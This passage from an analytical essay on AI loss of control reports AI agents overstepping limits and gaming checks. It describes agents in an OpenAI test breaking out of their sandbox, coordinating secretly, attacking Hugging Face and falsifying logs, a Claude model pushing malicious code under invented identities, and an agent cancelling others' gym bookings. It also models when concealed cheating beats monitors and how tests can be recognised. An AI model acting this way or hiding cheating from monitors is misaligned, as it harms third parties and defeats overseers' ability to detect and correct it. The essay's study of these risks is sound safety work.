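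Someone can keep the universal claim despite a counterexample by narrowing the class, for example to reinforcement learners that plan far ahead and can affect the outside world. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but everything it leaves out becomes a candidate for a restricted system.

### The selection argument

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, defend the argument that comes closest to showing that a class of systems must escape control. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that nobody could build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem that persists over time and is compatible with biological life. On this view, the only way to be safe is not to build artificial general intelligence.

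Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Ellen and Landry do not rely on what an AI wants. *The convergent dynamic we missed* distinguishes goals that a system pursues through internal planning from needs that selection imposes from outside. No dinosaur planned to fly, but feathers that helped their owners survive became more common. The same could happen to the chips, factories and code that make up a machine ecosystem. The argument runs roughly like this:

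1. Advanced AI becomes self-sufficient, so that machines make and maintain all their own parts.
2. The parts vary as machines replace hardware and learn new code.
3. Variants whose effects help them persist and spread become more common, whatever their designers intended.
4. Machines do best in conditions that would kill people. Making chips, for instance, involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
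5. No control system can keep detecting and correcting all the harmful effects of this process.

If all five premises are true, the Earth eventually becomes uninhabitable for people. The first premise describes the class of systems, so a system that still needs people to run its mines and factories is outside the class.

Critics question whether there would be enough variation for selection to work on. Error correction can make copying almost perfect. If machines attach a 256-bit fingerprint to each piece of code, a random copying error will slip through about once in $10^{77}$ faulty copies. But this protects only against accidental changes, and a learning system also changes its code deliberately. It would have to check those changes too, which is the problem Gumbau Mezquita raises about self-modification.

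Critics also doubt that the outcome must be whatever suits machines. They argue that machines could build their most toxic factories away from the Earth, and that a powerful system that wanted to protect people could restrain the others. Ellen replies that even if most machines built elsewhere, the few that stayed and spread would be enough to destroy the conditions people need to live.

So the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that no control system can keep up forever, which is far from obvious. A control system doesn't have to predict every effect of every part if it can notice that the air is getting worse and shut down whatever is responsible. A proof would have to show that every such system fails, including those run by machines much more capable than people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which sets out the argument step by step, notes that some researchers call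 it provable but claims only that it is plausible, which seems a fairer description for now.

### What "guaranteed eventually" means

The selection argument concerns the very long run. Over a long enough period, any constant yearly risk of escape makes escape practically certain. For example, at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one escape within a century is about 63 per cent.

But the yearly risk need not stay constant. Let $p_1$ be the risk in the first year, $p_2$ the risk in the second year if nothing has escaped yet, and so on. The chance that no system ever escapes is

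$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

As long as no single year makes escape certain, this product is zero only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, there is some chance that no system ever escapes. The first-year risk is 1 per cent in each row of the table.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of escape within 100 years | Chance of escape ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Certain |
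| Falls to 1/2 per cent, 1/3 per cent, 1/4 per cent and so on | 5 per cent | Certain |
| Falls by a twentieth each year | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Halves each year | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk of escape falls to a half, a third, a quarter of its first value and so on, escape is eventually certain, but the chance that it has happened does not reach one half for about $10^{30}$ years. If the risk instead falls by a twentieth each year, escape never becomes certain, yet it is more than three times as likely over the first century. A government that banned only the systems whose escape was inevitable would therefore ban the first kind and allow the second, which is more dangerous over that century.

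It is uncertain whether the real risk would fall, because better methods of control would lower it but more capable or more numerous systems would raise it. If each of a thousand systems had a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping each year, the chance that at least one would escape in a given year would be about 1 per cent.

A proof that escape is certain would have to show that the yearly risks add up to infinity, as they would if people could never push them below some fixed level above zero. The halting problem implies nothing about yearly risk. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern which goals favour staying on, not how likely an agent is to have such a goal or to succeed in resisting its overseers. Ellen and Landry's argument would make escape certain if its premises held, but it doesn't provide a rate, so someone who accepted it would not know whether escape would take ten years or a million.

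## What incidents and experiments have shown about control

None of these arguments gives a rate of escape, so estimating one requires looking at what AI systems have done. Until 2026, the evidence came mostly from experiments in which researchers set up an artificial temptation and watched what the systems did. Then, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems without being asked to.

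### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code, or "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open access to the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

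Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, reconstructed what followed. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands inside its production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

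Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in this. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

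The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

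Some agents learned to falsify parts of their activity records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These entries were all small tests that were easy to spot. The falsification was aimed at the scorer, and the investigators found little sign that it was also aimed at people.

### Eleven days, or ten weeks

How long the behaviour went unnoticed depends on where one starts counting. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI.

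| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised software service offline |
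| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The second message board ran for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to act. But staff had seen the first signs almost eight weeks before that alert, and nearly ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

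Most of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents never discussed running out of time together. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents went on to gain control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI then shut down the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and by 25 July, before the later pauses in training, had stopped all training and use of the research model.

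This incident was close to loss of control as defined so far, but did not meet the definition. People took weeks to understand what was happening, but could then stop it within days without giving up too much. It looks like what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. It would have been worse if the agents had been trying to hide from people, since OpenAI took this long to find agents that hardly tried.

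### Limits on the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days. They read transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning, but could not run the research model and had to ask OpenAI for any further data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The agreement limited them to seven questions about the incident. It excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

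Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose.

For serious incidents, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, search the training data and retrain the models with parts of that data left out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without that access, the independent account of the July incident describes well what the agents did but explains little about why. The explanation of how training contributed comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer.

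### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic's Claude models have behaved in similar ways to OpenAI's agents, which suggests that the cause is not specific to OpenAI. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) collects several cases. In three security exercises, an outside evaluator's machines were mistakenly connected to the internet, while the agents' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The agents broke into three real organisations. An older model carried on after concluding that its target was probably real, whereas a newer one stopped.

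In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a simulated target, with safeguards against hacking turned off. The agent found a real software project with a name similar to the target's. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented people to vouch for the code, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept it after someone had identified it as harmful. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

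The institute then replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so mistaking the scenario for a game probably does not explain the attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. As at OpenAI, the model could recognize that an act was wrong and still do it.

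All of these cases arose in security tests, where the task is to break into something. In a more ordinary case, the last example in Lu and Bengio, an Australian man asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places, tried this on the person at the front of the queue, and could not undo it. The harm was trivial, but it happened without anyone setting up a test or switching off a safeguard.

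### How far agents could get

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would let them succeed). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

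METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that METR keeps updating, includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's count. Twenty-five incidents in the list combine overreach with deception, and five include steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That is reassuring only where someone monitors the agents. At OpenAI, the logs existed, but staff didn't grasp their significance.

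METR admits that the pilot had weak accountability. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. Any bias this caused probably favored the companies.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Low risk that depends on limited capabilities is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can keep improvements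 to its safeguards but is constantly working to make its models more capable.

### The grade "weakly plausible"

The review of experiments by Uuk and colleagues rates loss of control "weakly plausible". That looks mild compared with the evidence above, partly because of how the review grades studies. For each study, three of the authors judged whether the test measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. One "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly "caution" makes it "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. A study needs mostly "reasonable" marks to be graded "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

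| Property | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest base |
| Reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow settings, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |
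| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The best study found against it |

No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Even a hundred more experiments with the same weakness would probably not change the overall grade. The grade also doesn't measure how the properties combine, although a system would need several of them at once to escape.

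The review stops at mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The incidents of 2026 supply some of the real victims that the experiments lacked, including a company, Hugging Face, and a gym customer who lost a place. I would now expect a higher grade for the evidence on reward hacking. The evidence of strategic deception is also stronger, although the agents at OpenAI were mostly deceiving a piece of software. The incidents add little on autonomous replication, because those agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep running somewhere else. Incidents are also weaker evidence than experiments in one way, because nobody chose the conditions and nobody knows how often agents in the same position behave well.

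### How far an incident should move an opinion

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a class of systems is uncontrollable. The odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says to multiply them by how much likelier the new evidence is if the class is uncontrollable than if it is controllable:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if uncontrollable})}{P(\text{evidence if controllable})}$$

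If the odds that a class is uncontrollable start at 1 to 9 (10 per cent), an incident that is four times more likely in an uncontrollable class than in a controllable one raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. That is a large change from one event, but still far from conclusive. Reaching 99 per cent from the same starting odds would take evidence that is 891 times more likely if the class is uncontrollable.

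If five independent incidents were each four times more likely when a class of AI systems cannot be controlled than when it can, together they would multiply the odds that it cannot by $4^5$, or 1,024. But incidents are seldom independent. Once people know that a training run rewarded cheating, they learn very little more from a second case of cheating by the same model.

Most of the argument about the July incident is over how likely it would have been if the class were controllable. If the incident had an 80 per cent chance of happening in an uncontrollable class and a 20 per cent chance in a controllable one, it would multiply the odds that the class is uncontrollable by four. But if impossible tasks, missing safeguards and overlooked alerts would have produced it 60 per cent of the time even in a controllable class, the factor falls to 1.33, and the probability that the class is uncontrollable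 rises only from 10 per cent to about 13. Someone who blames poor security and someone who blames the nature of agents can therefore read the same report and reach very different probabilities without either reasoning badly.

### Why good behaviour in tests counts for little

The same arithmetic applies when a model passes a test. A dangerous model that recognised 95 per cent of tests, and misbehaved only in the rest, would pass any given test 95 per cent of the time, while a safe model would always pass. If there is initially a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous in this way, a pass lowers that chance to about 9.5 per cent. If a dangerous model recognised only half of all tests, a pass would lower the chance to about 5 per cent, and if it recognised none, to zero.

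Running more tests helps less when the tests resemble each other, as tests from one laboratory tend to. A hundred passes would bring the probability below a tenth of one per cent if each test had an independent chance of fooling the model. But if the model can recognise all the tests by some shared feature, the passes after the first add no evidence.

Uuk and colleagues found somewhat more evidence against situational awareness than for it in models up to mid-2025, and noted that test scores may reflect memorised facts instead of self-knowledge. More recent evidence favours situational awareness. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 did and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to behave better, or the models may have become better at recognising the institute's scenarios. Researchers can exclude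 the runs in which a model mentions a test, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

Bad behaviour in tests is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, since a model that hides its intentions from testers has no reason to fail on purpose. It is still imperfect evidence, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that it wouldn't do to real people, as some of the Claude agents in the three security exercises perhaps did. That explanation is harder to accept for the Mythos 5 case, given what happened when the institute told the model that the target was real.

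### The class, the training or the security

OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it off course. It also traces the behaviour to training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. Part of the research model's training took place while the earlier message board was in use.

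On this account, the problem is specific and fixable. OpenAI reports that with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are good results, but if the failure rate fell from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company that runs a million agents should still expect ten failures.

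Yoshua Bengio attributes this misbehaviour to how all the leading developers build their models. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, begins with the point Stuart Russell made to US senators, that models trained to imitate people can pick up their goals. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the organisation where Bengio works, gives the wish not to die as an example. Reinforcement learning then makes models search for whatever actions earn reward, and a larger model with more training searches better. If Bengio is right, misbehaviour should become more serious as capabilities grow, and fixing one task or one sandbox won't change that.

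In the July incident, some agents ended their own runs with budget to spare so that others could learn from the result. This did nothing for their own scores, so reward alone does not easily explain it. The agents may have been imitating human loyalty, as Bengio suggests, or OpenAI's training in teamwork may have led them to do it. Comparing a model trained in teamwork with one trained without it might distinguish these explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that experiment.

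The evidence from other developers counts against blaming OpenAI alone, but models differ. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a coding experiment where a test contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated in 88 per cent of their runs, while two Claude models followed the specification without prompting. When the researchers added one sentence to specify which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent reported the conflict. One sentence should not have been enough to stop the cheating if it were built into every agent. However, the researchers had to foresee the conflict to write that sentence, and OpenAI had already instructed agents in ExploitGym to use only the intended flaw.

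Training the cheating away can also backfire. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) sets out a simple model of an agent that earns 1 point for passing a task it can't solve honestly, and loses the point if a monitor catches it cheating. Let $d_O$ be the chance of detection when it cheats openly, $d_K$ the chance when it conceals the cheating, and $c$ the extra cost of concealment. Concealment beats open cheating when

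$$d_O - d_K > c.$$

Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 if undetected and 0 if caught, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating. Either kind of cheating lowers the net reward by 0.1, and concealment lowers it by another 0.2. Open cheating then earns nothing on average, but concealed cheating earns 0.4, so training favours concealment. The developer would see cheating disappear from its reports. The monitor would have to catch more than 70 per cent of concealed cheating to make it worse than giving up, which earns 0. Redesigning the task so that cheating earns no reward even when undetected works better, because concealed cheating then has a negative net reward, but developers have to find the flaw in the task first.

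Lu and Bengio distinguish failures in how a model pursues its goal from failures in the system around it, such as weak passwords, excessive permissions and alerts that staff did not follow up. A better sandbox would have kept the July agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their tendency to cheat. That tendency matters more than the security failures when choosing a policy, because the next sandbox has to hold a more capable agent.

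The incidents are fairly strong evidence that today's training methods often produce agents that will break rules to complete a task. They are weaker evidence that every agent these methods could produce would do so, and weaker still that every system that plans over long horizons would, however it is built. Bengio's own proposal, the non-agentic Scientist AI, assumes that a system built with a different method would not behave this way.

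### Waiting for better evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before protections are in place.

The economist Joshua Gans had argued for waiting. *It's worse* (Gans 2026), written after the METR and Redwood investigation appeared, concludes that the time to act has come "much faster than I imagined" and that no good options are available. This is consistent with the earlier position, because Gans had promised to act once harm was close, and showing that takes far less evidence than showing that a whole class of systems can never be controlled. The sponsors of the bills to ban superintelligence, introduced within weeks, need more evidence than Gans does if they want the bans to be permanent.

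An escape by agents whose developer had fixed the known faults would be much more informative than a repeat of the July incident. If the tasks were solvable, training had not rewarded cheating, the safeguards were on and staff were watching, an attack of the same size would be hard to explain in a controllable class. The factor in Bayes' rule might then be 50 instead of four, which would raise the probability that the class is uncontrollable from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. No responsible laboratory would run that test on a dangerous system, so such evidence will probably come from an accident, if at all.

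## How likely loss of control must be before stopping is justified

Whether an 85 per cent or a 1 per cent chance that a class of systems is uncontrollable justifies stopping depends on what people would gain from the systems and what they would lose if control failed. Published answers differ widely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that launching a superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today on average, even with a chance of up to 97 per cent that it killed them all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the highest acceptable chance at 0.28 per cent. The arithmetic is right in both, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions.

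### A model of the three policies

Let $B$ be the benefit of unrestricted systems, $L$ the loss if people lose control, and $u$ the chance of that loss if developers build unrestricted systems. Restricted systems keep only a share of the benefit, now written $r$. They have a chance $i$ of failing disastrously themselves, and a chance $c$ of leading to a disastrous unrestricted system, for example because somebody removes the restrictions. Under a ban, the chance of disaster is $a$, since somebody may build the forbidden system anyway.

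| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build unrestricted systems | $B - uL$ |
| Build only restricted systems | $rB - (i + c)L$ |
| Abandon the class | $-aL$ |

These formulas are accurate when the chances are small. When they are large, each benefit also has to shrink in proportion to the chance of actually getting it. Restriction beats abandonment when

$$rB > (i + c - a)L.$$

Suppose $B$ is 1, $r$ is 0.4 and $L$ is 100, so the loss from losing control would be a hundred times the benefit of the systems. Restriction is then better than a ban only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the risk that remains under a ban. If restricted systems kept 80 per cent of the benefit instead of 40, the limit would be 0.8 points. If they kept 40 per cent but the loss were a thousand times the benefit, the limit would be 0.04 points.

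Suppose unrestricted systems are certain to escape, so that $u$ is 1. Building them then has an expected value of about −100, which rules them out unless the other policies are nearly as dangerous. But the choice between restriction and a ban does not depend on $u$. If restricted systems carry a total risk of 0.5 per cent and a ban leaves a risk of 0.2 per cent, restriction scores −0.1 and the ban −0.2, so restriction is better. If the restricted systems' risk is 0.7 per cent instead, restriction scores −0.3 and the ban is better.

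The certainty matters indirectly, because an unrestricted system built by conversion or in secret is as dangerous as any other. Let $k$ be the chance that restriction leads to such a system and $s$ the chance that somebody builds one despite a ban. Then $c$ is $ku$ and $a$ is $su$. With $k$ at 3 per cent, $s$ at 1 per cent and $i$ at 0.1 per cent, restriction adds 0.3 points of risk if a tenth of unrestricted systems end in disaster, and 2.1 points if all of them do. Restriction would be worth having in the first case but not in the second. If somebody were just as likely to build the system under a ban as under restriction, restriction would be worth having in both cases, because it would add only the 0.1 points from $i$.

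### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics sometimes do. A patient with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Bostrom points out that people will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and unless something changes, everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

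The simplest version of the argument compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. Somebody who kept that risk permanently would live about another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

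$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97 per cent.

In terms of the three-policy model, $B$ is the 1,360 years each person gains and $L$ is the 40 years each person loses. The loss is only 3 per cent of the benefit, whereas in the example above it was a hundred times the benefit. This 3,400-fold difference is why the result looks so strange to anyone who thinks of extinction as the worst possible outcome.

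The 97 per cent figure depends on superintelligence delivering the treatments and everyone getting them. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation includes only people who are already alive, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

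Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 per cent. But the survivors would have to get their 1,400 years of life from a system that nobody controls, and there seems to be little reason to count on that.

Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he advises moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could become a permanent ban or push the work into secrecy.

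Under Bostrom's model, never launching would also be the best choice if a launch were certain to kill everyone and research could never change that. The surgery comparison is an argument against treating a probability of death as enough reason to stop, but it gives no reason to operate on a patient who is certain to die during the operation.

### What restricted medicine would change

The simple calculation assumes that only superintelligence could extend people's lives. Suppose restricted AI could deliver 40 per cent of the extra years at no added risk. People would then expect to live 584 years without superintelligence, and launching it would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 58 per cent. If restricted AI could deliver 90 per cent of the extra years, the limit would be just under 10 per cent.

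The effect on timing is larger. In Bostrom's basic timing model, let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before launch, $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and $g$ the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. The best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+g}.$$

The table compares today's life expectancy with one of 200 years, assuming research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year.

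| Life expectancy while waiting | Chance of catastrophe at launch | Wait if the chance starts at 20 per cent | Wait if it starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9 years |
| 200 years | 4 per cent | 16 years | 24 years |

Better medicine makes people more willing to wait because fewer of them die while waiting. Bostrom accepts this and gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

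Bostrom doubts that such gains would come soon without superintelligence, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach billions of people. That is fair, but superintelligence would face much the same delays. In the model, the risk of death drops as soon as superintelligence is launched, which gives it an advantage over every other source of medicine that it might not have in practice.

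So the more that restricted systems can do, the weaker the case for accepting a high risk. If narrow tools and non-agentic predictors can do most of what medicine needs, people have little reason to accept a high risk by building an agent. If curing ageing requires a system that plans and acts by itself for years, $r$ is small and Bostrom's argument still mostly holds.

### People who are not yet born, and people who would refuse

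Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom held that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth no less than a hundred million lives. This implies that extinction would mean the loss of $10^{16}$ lives or more. Even if 8 billion people each gained 1,400 years of life, and each person's gain counted as 35 lives, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be about one in 36,000.

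People who care about future generations have a much stronger reason to wait. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which it is best to keep waiting as long as another year of safety research reduces the risk to humanity's survival from the launch by more than other dangers add in that year. Suppose a launch now would have a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. Somebody who follows Binder's rule would wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9 per cent, while somebody who counts only people alive now would wait 9 years and launch at 19 per cent.

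Permanently abandoning superintelligence could be a great loss in the long run, since an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats far into the future. Concern for future people therefore supports a temporary ban more than a permanent one, unless the evidence shows that researchers will never be able to control the systems better. The temporary ban would end once they could.

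Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and refuse even 1 per cent. This is a guess, not a survey result, but the calculation does have implications that hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom notes that $x$ can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people, because the other 4 per cent would live long enough to raise the average.

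Finally, Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban. The need for consent is a good reason for a company not to decide alone, but it doesn't obviously favour a ban. People who die of curable diseases during a ban have not consented either, and a majority could vote for any of the three policies.

### Why economists disagree by a factor of a hundred

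Economists usually ask what a planner who wants to maximise everyone's expected well-being would do. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, doubling somebody's income always adds the same amount of well-being, but if it is above 1, well-being can never rise past a fixed limit, however large the income.

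In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent but might kill everyone when people first use it. With risk aversion close to 1, a planner would accept a 35 per cent chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to 4.9 per cent, and with 3, to 1.9 per cent. Even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the planner with risk aversion of 2 would accept only a 7.1 per cent chance, because at that level of risk aversion there is a ceiling on how much wealth can improve wellbeing, and people would already be fairly close to it.

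That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If the AI also halved the yearly risk of death, which in Jones's model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the highest extinction risk the two more cautious planners would accept would rise to 29.0 and 26.5 per cent. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree on the main point, that people who accept a high risk of extinction do so mostly for the medical benefits.

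Jones's formula also implies that $r$ can be much larger than the share of economic growth that restriction preserves. With risk aversion of 2, an AI that raised growth to only 4 per cent would provide half the well-being of one that raised it to 10, because the first gains add the most well-being. If the unrestricted AI would also halve the risk of death, a restricted one that achieved the whole medical gain but no extra growth would keep 85 per cent of the total benefit.

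Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In their main case, annual growth rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent, future well-being counts for 3 per cent less each year, and risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner would accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. That limit rises to about 45 per cent if risk aversion is 1 and falls to roughly one in 87,000 if it is 2.

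The paper also calculates what the planner would do if extinction were certain but came later, which is close to the case of a class of systems that will eventually escape control. In the main case, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. That threshold falls to 42 years if risk aversion is 1. A planner who discounts the future can therefore accept a guaranteed catastrophe if it is distant enough. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the discounting.

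Growiec and Prettner's planner is much more cautious than Jones's, partly because of risk aversion and partly because it places a higher value on life. Jones uses evidence on how much money people demand for risking their lives, and concludes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times the average person's annual consumption. Growiec and Prettner don't fit their model to such evidence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. In their main case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for somebody who spends $40,000 a year. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, the planner in their main case would accept a risk of about 16 per cent.

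It is therefore hard to defend 0.28 per cent as a measure of the risk people would take with their own lives, but it may still be a reasonable limit on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that people can accept some risk of dying because their children may survive them, whereas nobody survives extinction. Jones says that many people would regard a 10 per cent chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though the two count equally in the models.

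The next table expresses these limits in terms of the three-policy model. The last column gives the highest acceptable risk from a restricted system that keeps 40 per cent of the benefit, if the alternative is a ban that everyone obeys.

| Calculation | Highest acceptable risk, unrestricted | $L$ as a multiple of $B$ | Highest acceptable risk, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97 per cent | 0.03 | 93 per cent |
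| Bostrom, 3 per cent discounting | 44 per cent | 1.3 | 24 per cent |
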